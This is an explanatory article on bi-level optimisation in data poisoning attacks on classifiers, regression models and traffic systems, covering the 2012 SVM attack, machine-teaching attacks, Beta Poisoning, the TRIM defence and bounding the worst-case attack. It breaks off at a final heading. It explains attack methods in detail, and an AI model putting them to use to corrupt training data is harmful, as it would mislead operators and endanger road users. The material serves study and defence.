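# Bi-level optimisation in data perturbation attacks on learned systems and in transport security

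## What a data perturbation attack is, and why it has two levels

A data perturbation attack is a deliberate change to the data that a learned system relies on, made so that the system gives results that suit the attacker. A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, traffic forecasting tools and the vision systems of automated cars all work this way. The attacker can change some of the numbers, images or messages that go into the program without touching the program itself.

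*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Two years later, another group wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email and let a spam filter train on it. The filter gave those words higher spam scores and began to block legitimate email.

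The harm one such message does depends on how it combines with all the other mail in training, so nobody could judge it by reading the message. An attacker who wants the most effect therefore has to work out in advance how the learner (whoever fits the model, and the software that does the fitting) will respond to each possible change. This is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it, usually called a bi-level problem. At the upper level the attacker chooses the data, and at the lower level the learner fits a model to them.

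### Models, losses and traffic data

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its training data are a list of examples. Most commonly, each example pairs some measurements, called features, with a correct answer, called the label. For instance, the features might be a vehicle's speed and acceleration, and the label might be "lorry" or "car". The loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the labels, and training searches for the parameters that make the loss on the training data as small as possible. This procedure is the same no matter who supplied an example, so false examples influence the parameters just as true ones do.

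Road transport is exposed because so much of its data comes from outside. Wang, Wang and Ban's 2024 survey, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, groups the sources into three categories: vehicles and their users, the radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment, and the infrastructure itself. A modern car may find its position with a satellite receiver, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distance by laser. It may also broadcast its speed, position and braking to nearby vehicles. Map services gather location reports from phones. Road authorities have their own detectors, but some newer ones count travellers by picking up Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals, and researchers consider these easier to deceive than the traditional loops in the road.

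The engineer who runs a set of traffic lights may thus depend on data from satellites, cars and phones that belong to other people. Errors in this data can make traffic worse. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong estimate of the queue at a junction can lead to bad signal timings and more delay, and that a jammed road that the system classes as clear can draw in more drivers.

### A line through three points

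The smallest useful example needs no computer. Suppose the learner fits a straight line, with height a at x = 0 and slope b, to three points at x = −1, 0 and 1 whose heights are y₁, y₂ and y₃. The method of least squares picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. For these positions the answer is

b = (y₃ − y₁)/2 and a = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/3.

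An attacker who raises y₃ by d, or lowers y₁ by d, raises the slope by d/2. Raising or lowering the middle point by d shifts the whole line up or down by d/3 but doesn't change the slope. (Moving that point sideways can change the slope, because the formula for b then changes too.) So an attacker who can alter one measurement and wants a steeper line should leave the middle one alone, but needs the formula for the fit to work this out.

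The best point to alter also depends on the aim. If the line is used to forecast the height at x = 2, the forecast is a + 2b = −(2/3)y₁ + (1/3)y₂ + (4/3)y₃. The middle point now has a small effect, and an error of d in y₃ moves the forecast by 4d/3, more than the error itself.

If the heights are 0, 1 and 2, the fitted slope is 1. An attacker who wants a flat line can lower y₃ from 2 to 0, but the new line misses the middle point by 2/3 and the other two by 1/3. The attacker can instead lower y₃ by 1 and raise y₁ by 1, which makes all three heights equal to 1, so the line passes exactly through them. The total alteration is 2 in both cases, but each change in the second attack is half as large as the single change in the first, and anyone who checked the quality of the fit would find nothing wrong.

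### The general problem

The same structure carries over to any model that someone fits by minimising a loss. The attacker's problem is to

maximise A(θ∗(δ)) over all δ in Δ,

where θ∗(δ) is a value of θ that minimises L(D(δ), θ).

D denotes the clean training data and δ (delta) the attacker's changes to it, so the learner receives D(δ). The perturbation budget Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, limited by how many points they may alter or add and by how much. θ (theta) denotes the parameters, L the training loss, and θ∗(δ) the parameters produced by training on the altered data. A is the attacker's objective, a number that is higher when the outcome suits the attacker better. In the example, D is the three points, θ is the pair (a, b), L is the sum of squared gaps, and A might be the slope.

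A common budget is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is a small number that keeps it inconspicuous. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, splits the data set into a clean part and a part the attacker controls, and applies δ only to the controlled part.

The changes δ usually affect the attacker's objective A only through the fitted parameters. The problem has a second level because the attacker cannot compare two candidate changes without knowing which parameters training would produce under each. In the three-point example, a formula gives θ∗(δ), so the attacker can substitute it into A and get an ordinary one-level problem. Most models have no such formula. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that the early attacks on classical models all required a lower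 level with an exact solution. If training can find that solution but no formula gives it, the attacker can still use the derivative of the fitted parameters with respect to the data.

The attacker moves first and the learner second. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s analysed markets in which one firm commits to its output and a rival then responds. The leader's advantage comes from predicting that response. The learner is an odd follower because it usually minimises L on whatever data arrive, without accounting for a leader. If the people running it suspect an attack, they may screen the data or change the loss, and an attacker who planned for the old procedure has then solved the wrong lower-level problem.

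Several values of θ may also tie for the smallest loss, as often happens in large neural networks, and A may differ between them. The attacker then has to assume something about which one training will produce. In the optimistic version of a bi-level problem, ties are resolved in the leader's favour, and in the pessimistic version they are resolved against the leader.

### What the attacker may want

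The main kinds of attack differ in A but share the same lower level. Let V be a set of clean examples not used in training, and let L(V, θ) be the loss on them.

The crudest kind of attack, an indiscriminate one, aims to make the model bad at everything. Its objective is A = L(V, θ∗(δ)), the loss of the poisoned model on ordinary examples. The two levels then conflict because, as Cinà and colleagues observe, the learner minimises error and the attacker maximises it, on data from the same distribution.

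A targeted attack is narrower. The attacker may want the model to take one particular stop sign for a speed limit and to read every other sign correctly. Let T be the chosen examples, with the labels that the attacker wants for them. Then

A = −L(V, θ∗(δ)) − L(T, θ∗(δ)),

and the attacker wants both losses small. The first term is there for concealment, because a model that fails on ordinary examples invites inspection. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call the targeted case a min-min problem, since attacker and learner both minimise something. A bi-level problem is therefore not always a head-on contest, and the learner can reach a perfectly good loss while the attacker gets what they came for.

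In a backdoor attack, examples that carry a trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, replace T. The attacker plants the trigger in the training data with a false label and shows it again when the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

Cinà and colleagues write these cases as one expression, A = αL(V, θ∗) − βL(T, θ∗). Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the indiscriminate attack. Setting α = −1 and β = 1 gives the targeted attack, or the backdoor attack if the examples in T contain the trigger. The sign of β depends on how T is labelled. If the examples keep their true labels, the attacker wants the loss on them to be large, so β becomes −1. Wang and colleagues write their backdoor objective this way.

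In a model-targeted attack, the attacker picks parameters θ₀ in advance and looks for the δ that brings the learner's parameters closest to them. The objective is A = −‖θ∗(δ) − θ₀‖, which does not include the learner's errors. The flat line through the three points was a similar case, but with a target only for the slope. Vassilev and colleagues use the similar term "model poisoning" only for an adversary who controls the parameters directly and does not need to change the data.

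### The threat model

A formula does not specify who could carry out the attack, so security researchers write down a threat model. Cinà and colleagues and Wang and colleagues divide it into four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by goal, knowledge and capability, but replace strategy with the learning method and the stage at which the attack happens. Each of the four parts appears in the bi-level problem.

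The attacker's goal determines A. Security engineers distinguish attacks on availability, which make a system useless to everyone, from attacks on integrity, which make it produce errors the attacker has chosen. Wang and colleagues instead classify transport attacks by whether they affect a single road user, a local corridor, or a whole network.

The attacker's capability determines Δ. An attacker may be able to change features, labels or both. An attack that changes only labels is called a label-flip attack, and one that must leave them unchanged is called a clean-label attack. Clean-label attacks are realistic where the attacker doesn't control the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. The share of the data that the attacker controls matters at least as much. Cinà and colleagues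 class anything up to 10% of the training set as small and up to 30% as medium. They find attacks that need nearly all of it unimpressive, because success is then unsurprising.

Whether the attacker can work out θ∗(δ) depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the training data, the type of model and the settings of the training procedure. In a black-box attack, they know none of this and can at most query the model and see its answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without full knowledge can build a surrogate model, a stand-in fitted to similar data, solve the bi-level problem for it and hope that the same changes harm the real model. Cinà and colleagues call this a black-box attack, while Vassilev and colleagues call it grey-box, so an attack said to work "in the black-box setting" may still rely on partial knowledge.

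Researchers use white-box assumptions, which favour the attacker, to find the worst case. Most of the transport attacks that Wang and colleagues reviewed rely on them. Wang and colleagues also point out that a fully informed attack is more likely to succeed once launched, but fewer people can launch it. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the test examples, which papers often leave unstated. In some targeted attacks, researchers tune the altered data to one image and then measure success on the same image, so a change of light or camera angle might be enough to defeat the attack.

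Strategy, finally, is the method for choosing δ. It may be an attempt to solve the bi-level problem, or it may be a shortcut.

### How standard the formulation is

Goldblum and colleagues make the strongest claim, that data poisoning in general is a bi-level problem and that methods which do not look bi-level are heuristics for solving it. Cinà and colleagues take a similar view and use a single expression to describe three kinds of attack. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, list bi-level optimisation as one of six families of algorithm, alongside simple heuristics, label flipping, feature-space attacks, influence-based methods and generative models. Vassilev and colleagues mention it after label flipping as one way to construct an attack on availability, and warn that it may require white-box access.

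These positions can be reconciled. The bi-level problem is the standard definition of the best possible attack in this literature, but attackers have many other ways to construct an attack. Solving the bi-level problem takes a lot of computation, and an attacker may accept a weaker attack that takes less. BadNets, the first well-known backdoor attack, did not optimise the data. The 2017 attack pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels, and the trained network then gave images with the patch the label the attacker had chosen. Label flipping can be just as simple, though Cinà and colleagues report that random flips may be far less effective than the best choice of labels to flip, and that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known.

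Feature collision, a shortcut for attacking image classifiers, shows the risk of ignoring the second level. It suits cases where the learner takes a pretrained network, freezes its inner layers and trains only the last one. The attacker alters a training image until the frozen layers represent it almost identically to the target image, so the last layer tends to give both the same label. Because the inner layers stay fixed, the attacker has no lower-level problem to solve for them. But if the learner retrains them too, the two representations diverge, and Cinà and colleagues cite experiments in which the attack then failed completely. A defender who tests a system only against such shortcuts may overestimate its security.

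### The transport version

Wang and colleagues apply the framework to roads with two adjustments, one of them to the vocabulary. In most of the security literature, including the NIST taxonomy, poisoning means altering the data used to fit a model. An attack on the inputs of a finished model is usually called evasion or, more plainly, a test-time attack. Wang and colleagues call both "data poisoning", "with a little abuse of the terminology". Most of the transport attacks they found happen at the decision stage, so readers who take "poisoning" in its narrow sense will misjudge much of the transport literature.

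Poisoning training data and falsifying data at the decision stage can be different mathematical problems. If a trained forecaster only turns inputs into outputs, false inputs leave its parameters unchanged, and the attacker has no second minimisation to predict. But some traffic-signal controllers solve a new optimisation problem every time data arrive, so false data at the decision stage pass through a lower level, just as poisoned training data do.

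The other adjustment makes the lower level more general. Wang and colleagues replace the minimisation with the condition that θ∗ belongs to the solutions that some transport application S produces from the altered data. They then give S three forms.

The first is optimisation, as in the general problem above. It covers training a vehicle classifier on speeds and accelerations, and it covers signal control, where θ∗ is a sequence of control settings that minimises delay or another objective over a period of time. Signal control need not involve learning, but the attacker's calculation has the same form.

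Other systems follow rules of motion and do not explicitly minimise anything. For these, the lower level is a dynamic system, dθ/dt = M(D(δ)), where θ is now a state such as a position or a traffic density, t is time, and M is the rule by which the state changes in response to the data. The paper's example is a navigation filter that combines satellite readings with motion sensors. Each new position estimate depends on the previous ones, so a false reading can keep affecting later estimates. Strictly, this is no longer a bi-level problem, since only the attacker optimises, but the attacker still has to predict how the system will respond.

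In the remaining form, the black box, the system is too complex or too well hidden for the attacker to write down, so the attacker replaces S with an approximation, often one learned from queries. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of traffic signals that take data from connected vehicles. The researchers first learned the control logic with a surrogate model, then used that model to design false vehicle data. Because the attacker is now fitting a model too, any error in that fit carries over into the attack.

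## How a support vector machine responds to poisoned data

An attacker who knows the equations that a trained model satisfies can predict how it will respond to poisoned data without building an approximation from queries. A trained support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two features), satisfies such equations. In 2012 these equations became the basis of the first well-known attack to treat poisoning as a bi-level problem and search for a solution by gradient ascent.

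### The line and its margin

Let each example have features x and a label y of +1 or −1. The classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the class from its sign. The weights w set the direction of the line f(x) = 0, and b sets its position. The lines f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 run parallel to it on either side, and the strip between them, of width 2/‖w‖, is the margin. If a line can separate the classes completely, the best one is the one with the widest margin that contains no examples.

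Real classes usually overlap, so training allows each example some slack, ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), which measures how far the example falls short of the edge of the strip on its own side. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where C is the price of slack. A small C gives a wide margin and tolerates more violations. This is a case of strong regularisation, the general name for penalties that keep a model's parameters small.

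The solution has the form w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Examples beyond the strip have αᵢ = 0 and are called reserve points. Examples inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line have αᵢ = C, and those exactly on the edge of the strip generally have a value in between. All examples with αᵢ above zero are support vectors, and only they determine the line.

With C = 1, a negative example at −1 and positive examples at 1 and 3, a one-dimensional support vector machine places its boundary at 0, halfway between the two nearest opposing examples. Moving the example at 3 out to 10 does not affect the boundary, while moving the one at 1 to 2 shifts it to 0.5. A poisoned point therefore has an effect only if it is a support vector. Its αᵢ cannot exceed C, but its contribution to w also depends on xᵢ, so a mislabelled point far from the rest of the data can change w substantially.

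### The 2012 attack

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) asked where an attacker should put a single extra training point to do the most damage. Earlier poisoning research had covered only simple anomaly detectors. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues call the 2012 attack the pioneering work on bi-level poisoning.

The attacker fixes the label of the new point and searches for features that maximise the total slack the retrained classifier would incur on a separate validation set. Biggio and colleagues assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, though they called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic.

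They used the optimality conditions of the trained classifier to find which way to move the point. Every support vector on the edge of the margin satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights balance across the two classes, so that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. If the attacker moves the new point by a tiny amount and no example changes group (reserve points stay reserve points, and so on), the same equations must hold after retraining. Differentiating them gives a set of linear equations for the rates at which b and the weights of the edge points change, which the attacker can solve without retraining the classifier.

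The attack starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped. The attacker computes the gradient of the validation loss, moves the point a short, fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss, updates the classifier and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be short because the gradient is valid only while no point changes group. If the new point becomes a reserve point, its weight drops to zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. For a linear classifier, the validation loss can keep rising as the point moves away, so the attacker has to confine the point to a box.

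Biggio and colleagues checked the method on two artificial clouds of points in the plane, where they could retrain the classifier for every possible position of the added point and map the resulting error. The search ended in a corner of the box for the linear classifier. It also worked for a classifier with a curved boundary, which replaces the products between examples with a similarity measure called a kernel. For that classifier, the search found the position with the highest classification error in the mapped area.

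The next experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features. The tasks were to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and C = 1. Adding one attack image, about 1% of the enlarged training set, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Adding the starting image with only its label flipped raised the error much less. During the attack, the foot of the 7 straightened until the digit resembled a 1, and the lower part of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8.

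These figures come from example runs. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over random samples, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned data but varied a good deal between runs, which they attributed to the small data sets. Adding one image to a training set of only 100 can matter a lot, but the same image would probably have less effect in a set of thousands.

The researchers also added points one at a time instead of optimising them together. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that each new point depended on the training data at that moment, including earlier attack points. This is simpler than a joint search but may miss combinations that work better. In practice, the attacker must also control the label, so the method does not work as a clean-label attack. The attacker must then turn the chosen features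 back into a real object, which is easy for pixels and much harder for email.

### The implicit gradient

The derivative of the fitted parameters with respect to the data is the implicit gradient. Its derivation is easiest for a learner whose loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction, and whose parameters face no constraints. Such a loss has exactly one minimum. Write x for the data the attacker can alter and θ∗(x) for the fitted parameters. At the minimum the slope of the loss is zero:

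∇θL(x, θ∗(x)) = 0.

This holds for every x, so its derivative with respect to x is zero too. The data affect the left-hand side directly and through θ∗, which gives

H · dθ∗/dx + M = 0, and hence dθ∗/dx = −H⁻¹M.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ, known as the Hessian, and M holds the mixed derivatives, first with respect to θ and then x. Strong convexity guarantees that H has an inverse. If the attacker's objective A depends on the data only through θ∗, the chain rule gives

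dA/dx = ∇θA · dθ∗/dx.

A one-parameter learner is enough to check the formula. Let the loss be (t − x)²/2 + kt²/2, where t is the parameter, x is the only data point and k > 0 sets the strength of a pull towards zero. Setting the derivative t − x + kt to zero gives t = x/(1 + k), so dt/dx = 1/(1 + k). The formula gives the same result, with H = 1 + k and M = −1. With k = 1, moving x from 2 to 3 moves t from 1 to 1.5. A larger k makes this shift smaller, so regularisation limits the attacker's influence here.

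The prediction is exact here because t is proportional to x. If the attacker wants to raise t² instead, the gradient at x = 2 is 2t × ½ = 1, which predicts a rise of 1 for a move to x = 3. The actual rise is 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. An attacker who takes large steps therefore has to recompute the gradient along the way.

Inverting the Hessian takes a lot of computation for large models. Cinà notes in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* that the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by about eight.

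The support vector machine doesn't quite meet the conditions of the derivation. Its slack is not differentiable at the edge of the margin, so the rate of change can jump when an example crosses that edge. Biggio and colleagues handled this by taking short steps. In queue-length estimation at traffic signals, however, active constraints can make the ordinary gradient unusable, and on vehicle data the search can stop early.

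### Poisoning as teaching

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned the calculation into a general procedure. They started from machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who knows how a student learns can design the best lesson for a chosen goal. An attacker with a target model has the same problem, with the learner as the student and the training set as the lesson. Machine teaching had previously covered only a few special kinds of learner, and the bi-level formulation extended it to many more.

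Their attacker minimises the sum of a risk and an effort. The risk is, for example, the squared distance between the learned weights and the target weights, and the effort measures how far the altered data are from the originals. Large changes are therefore penalised but need not be forbidden. Unlike the 2012 attack, this one can change the features of all the training examples at once.

Mei and Zhu then replaced the lower level by its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a learner without constraints, these require only that the slope of the loss be zero. Each constraint adds a term to that equation, scaled by a number called a multiplier. The multiplier of an inequality constraint cannot be negative, and it must be zero unless the two sides of the constraint are equal. The learned parameters must also satisfy the constraints. If the learner's problem is convex and meets some regularity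 conditions, any parameters that satisfy the KKT conditions solve the lower level. The attacker can therefore treat the KKT conditions as ordinary constraints and solve a single-level problem.

The new problem is still hard to solve, because the parameters depend on the data only implicitly. Mei and Zhu alternate between a gradient step on the data and retraining. They compute the gradient by differentiating the equalities among the KKT conditions. The data update as printed adds the gradient, but minimising requires subtracting it. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, they note that the Hessian always has an inverse. The method needs data that can change continuously, so it doesn't cover flipped class labels.

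In one experiment, the attacker wanted a support vector machine trained on 1,600 wines to treat alcohol as the only sign of quality. The optimised attack reduced the risk to zero with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved each wine to the nearest point consistent with the target model. In another experiment, the attacker wanted logistic regression to ignore the word "credit" in 4,601 emails. That took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's frequency from every email.

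One attack targeted a straight line fitted to the number of days a year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. The true slope was −0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to hide the warming trend. The best attack tilted the whole record slightly when effort was measured as the sum of squared changes, but altered only the final year when effort was the sum of absolute changes. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the formulas in the paper imply that no year's count changes by more than 5 days under the squared measure, while the final year's count changes by about 172 days under the absolute measure.

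Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders use such calculations to decide which data an analyst should check. Both attacks flatten the line completely, but an analyst would easily catch an extra 172 days of ice and could miss a drift of at most 5 days. The choice of effort function therefore matters a great deal to the defender, who cannot know which one an attacker chose.

### Whether linear classifiers need the bi-level problem

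In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) questioned whether an attacker needs bi-level optimisation to poison a linear classifier. Biggio also co-developed the 2012 attack. The paper's alternative, Beta Poisoning, puts points with one label where examples of the other class are densest. To estimate the density at x, the attacker averages exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h) over a sample of that class, where h is the average distance between its members. The attack does not use the victim's training set or parameters and never retrains the victim model.

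To save more work, the attacker builds each poisoned point as a weighted sum of a few real examples and searches only over the weights (β in the paper). Fifteen weights were enough to replace 784 pixel values for the digits, and 30 replaced 3,072 values for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

The experiments covered linear support vector machines and logistic regression with C = 1 and C = 100. The digit tasks were 4 against 0 and 9 against 8, with 400 training images, and the photograph tasks were frog against ship and horse against ship, with 300 training images. Each test set had 1,000 images, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They compared Beta Poisoning, a heuristic, with random label flips and with two bi-level attacks, the 2012 attack and a later version of it for logistic regression. They plotted accuracy but did not tabulate error rates, and judged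 Beta Poisoning's results "comparable, or even better" than those of the bi-level attacks. The running times below are for attacks in which poisoned points make up a fifth of the final training set.

| Learner and data | Bi-level attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 123–168 s | about 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits | 261–460 s | about 11 s |
| Support vector machine, photographs | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
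| Logistic regression, photographs | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

The slowest bi-level attack took almost five hours, and the heuristic did the same job in seven seconds. An attacker who just wants a linear classifier to fail therefore has a strong reason to prefer the heuristic. The comparison is weaker evidence about the best possible attack, because the bi-level methods it tested climb to a local maximum, and Biggio and colleagues had themselves called theirs "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure". Researchers have since found exact solutions for some regression models. The running times aren't fixed either, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes a bi-level attack that needs little computation.

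The heuristic depends on the learner being linear. A straight boundary cannot bend around a clump of mislabelled points in the middle of a class, so the whole line has to shift or tilt. A more flexible model can enclose the clump and leave the rest of its boundary nearly unchanged. This would explain why *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* (Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü, 2022) reports that the attack is ineffective against neural networks, even with other density estimates. Among linear classifiers, the attack works best when regularisation is weak, and it also works with three classes. It does not help an attacker who wants particular weights, as Mei and Zhu's does, because the density of a class contains no information about them.

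The faster method also leaves its poisoned points less well concealed. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that these points lie close together and near the mean of the class under attack. Both parts of the method contribute to this, because sums of typical examples tend to land near the mean and the density is also high there. A filter that looks for isolated outliers could easily miss the poisoned points, so Gulciftci and Gursoy looked for points that are suspiciously close to others.

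One of their defences flags any example whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is below a threshold. Another flags examples too close to the mean of the opposite class. With a fifth of the data poisoned, both found every poisoned point in the digits and in CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. A version that needs no threshold groups examples by their distance to that mean. It was perfect on the digits and 99.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. The weakest defence compares the majority label among an example's nearest neighbours with the majority in a group twice as large. It caught nearly all the poisoned points, but 38–45% of the examples it flagged were genuine.

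The perfect scores somewhat overstate how well the defences would work in practice. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which they could identify because they knew which points were poisoned. A real defender would have to guess the threshold, and one that is too high removes good data. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the filter and spreads the poisoned points out, accepting that some will fall in less dense regions.

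## The search for the worst attack on a regression model

Gradient ascent, the method behind the 2012 attack on support vector machines, stops at the first point from which no small change helps. A far more harmful attack may exist elsewhere, and the search gives no sign of it. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, y = wx, by least squares. The only genuine example is x = 1, y = 1, and the attacker adds a second example with y = 1 and any x between −1 and 1. The fitted slope is

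w = (1 + x)/(1 + x²),

and the attacker wants the squared error on the genuine example, (1 − w)², to be as large as possible. A search that starts at x = 0.5 climbs to x ≈ 0.41 and stops there, with an error of 0.043. At x = −1 the slope is 0 and the error is 1, about 23 times larger.

An attacker who stops at 0.043 misses an opportunity, but a defender who runs the same search to test the model may wrongly conclude that it is safe, because 0.043 is only a lower bound on the maximum damage. The defender needs an upper bound, which no attack within the budget can exceed. Since 1 + x lies between 0 and 2, and 1 + x² between 1 and 2, w must lie between 0 and 2, so the error can't exceed 1. The attack at x = −1 reaches that limit, so it is the worst one, and the defender doesn't need to try other values of x.

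In a maximisation problem, the primal bound is the value of the best solution found so far, and the dual bound is a proven upper limit on the value of any solution. If the two are equal, the solution found is globally optimal. Otherwise, the gap between them limits how much more damaging an undiscovered attack could be.

### Attacks on linear regression and the TRIM defence

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted the gradient attack to linear regression, which predicts a number such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker adds training points chosen to maximise the model's mean squared error. They also built an attack that needs less computation and less knowledge. It draws points from a normal distribution fitted to clean data, pushes each feature to one end of its allowed range, queries the model for a prediction, and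 sets the response to the opposite extreme.

The same paper introduced TRIM, a defence that later researchers have used as a benchmark. Suppose a defender has 110 points and believes 10 are poisoned. TRIM fits the model to a random 100 of them and measures the error on each of the 110. It then keeps the 100 points with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats until the selection stops changing. Jagielski and colleagues reported that older defences, including methods from robust statistics, did not work very well against their attacks. With TRIM, the mean squared error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for every attack, model and dataset they tried.

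That 1% is again a lower bound on the possible damage, because it covers only the attacks the researchers tested. TRIM is also a local search in which each round can only reduce the total error of the points it keeps, so it can settle on a bad selection that happens to fit well. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, soon reported a stronger attack on regression.

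TRIM also depends on the defender's guess of how many points are poisoned. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, ran it with guesses from 0 to 10% and found that errors in either direction hurt. A guess that is too low leaves poisoned points in the data, and one that is too high removes genuine points that the model may need.

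### From two levels to one

Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt looked for an upper bound in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, published in November 2026. Their attacker adds q points with labels fixed in advance and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the total logistic loss on the clean training data. The learner chooses coefficients β to minimise the loss on the clean and added points plus a penalty λ‖β‖².

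The penalty makes the learner's problem strongly convex, so it has exactly one solution, the point where the gradient is zero:

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ + 2λβ = 0.

The sum runs over all the points, yᵢ is a label of 0 or 1, and pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−β·xᵢ)) is the predicted probability of label 1. A gradient attack differentiates this equation to get the implicit gradient. Moreira Costa and colleagues instead use it as a constraint in a single-level problem like Mei and Zhu's, and solve for the poisoned features and β together.

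The single-level problem is still hard to solve because it multiplies unknowns by each other. For a poisoned point, both x and β are unknown. Their product appears inside p, and the equation then multiplies p by x again. A constraint is convex if the midpoint of any two solutions is also a solution, and products of unknowns break this rule. For example, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both satisfy uv = 1, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) gives about 1.56. Without convexity, a local optimum is no longer guaranteed to be global.

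### Confining the products

The paper's main contribution is to rewrite the problem so that only a few simple products remain. For each point, let t be its score β·x, with the sign reversed if the label is 1, so that a larger t means a worse prediction. The point's loss is then φ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Let a be the slope of φ at t. It equals the distance between the predicted probability and the label, so it lies between 0 and 1.

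Moreira Costa and colleagues treat a as a separate unknown. The zero-gradient equation becomes Σ s·a·x + 2λβ = 0, where s is +1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1. For clean points, whose features are known, this is linear. But the solver could now pick values of a that don't match t, so something has to tie them together. Convex conjugacy, a standard tool for pairing a convex function with a second one built from its slopes, supplies the inequality

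φ(t) + φ*(a) − at ≥ 0, where φ*(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a).

The left-hand side is zero only if a is the true slope at t. At t = 0 the true slope is 0.5, so a = 0.5 gives zero, while a = 0.9 gives about 0.37.

Adding the constraint that these left-hand sides sum to zero or less forces every one of them to be zero, since none can be negative. The sum still contains the products at. However, taking the scalar product of the zero-gradient equation with β shows that they add up to −2λ‖β‖². After that substitution the constraint reads

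Σ [φ(t) + φ*(a)] + 2λ‖β‖² ≤ 0,

and it is convex. For each poisoned point, the researchers then replace the unknown features x by h = ax, which makes the whole zero-gradient equation linear. The only non-convex constraint left is at = s(β·h), one for each poisoned point, with one product on the left and one per coefficient on the right. The same substitutions make the attacker's objective concave, the convenient shape for a maximisation.

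### Branch-and-bound

A solver can handle such products if each unknown has a known range. The regularisation penalty provides one by limiting the size of the coefficients. With N points in total, the length of β is below √(N log 2/(2λ)), whatever the attacker does.

The solver first replaces each product w = uv with the four linear McCormick inequalities. If u and v both lie between 0 and 1, these are w ≥ 0, w ≥ u + v − 1, w ≤ u and w ≤ v. They are looser than the equation w = uv. At u = v = 0.5, they allow any w from 0 to 0.5, although the correct value is 0.25. The relaxed problem is convex, so the solver can find its global maximum. Every solution allowed in the original problem is also allowed in the relaxed one, so this maximum is a dual bound.

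The solver then splits the ranges and repeats the calculation on each piece. With u and v between 0.5 and 1, the inequalities allow w to vary by only 0.125 at u = v = 0.75, a quarter of the earlier slack. The solver can discard any piece whose dual bound is below the error of the best attack found so far. In the opening example, x between 0.5 and 1 puts w between 0.75 and 1.6, so the error there is at most 0.36. A solver that has already found x = −1 can discard that piece without splitting it further.

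The amount of splitting depends on the number of products. The formulation has about 125 products with the smallest budget on a dataset of banknotes, and more than 16,000 with the largest budget on a dataset of emails.

One upper bound can be computed without a solver. If the learner sets every coefficient to zero, each point gets a probability of ½ and a loss of log 2. Training finds coefficients whose total loss is no higher than with all zeros, so the loss on the clean points can never exceed N log 2. Moreira Costa and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this bound as a baseline.

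### What an hour of computation could prove

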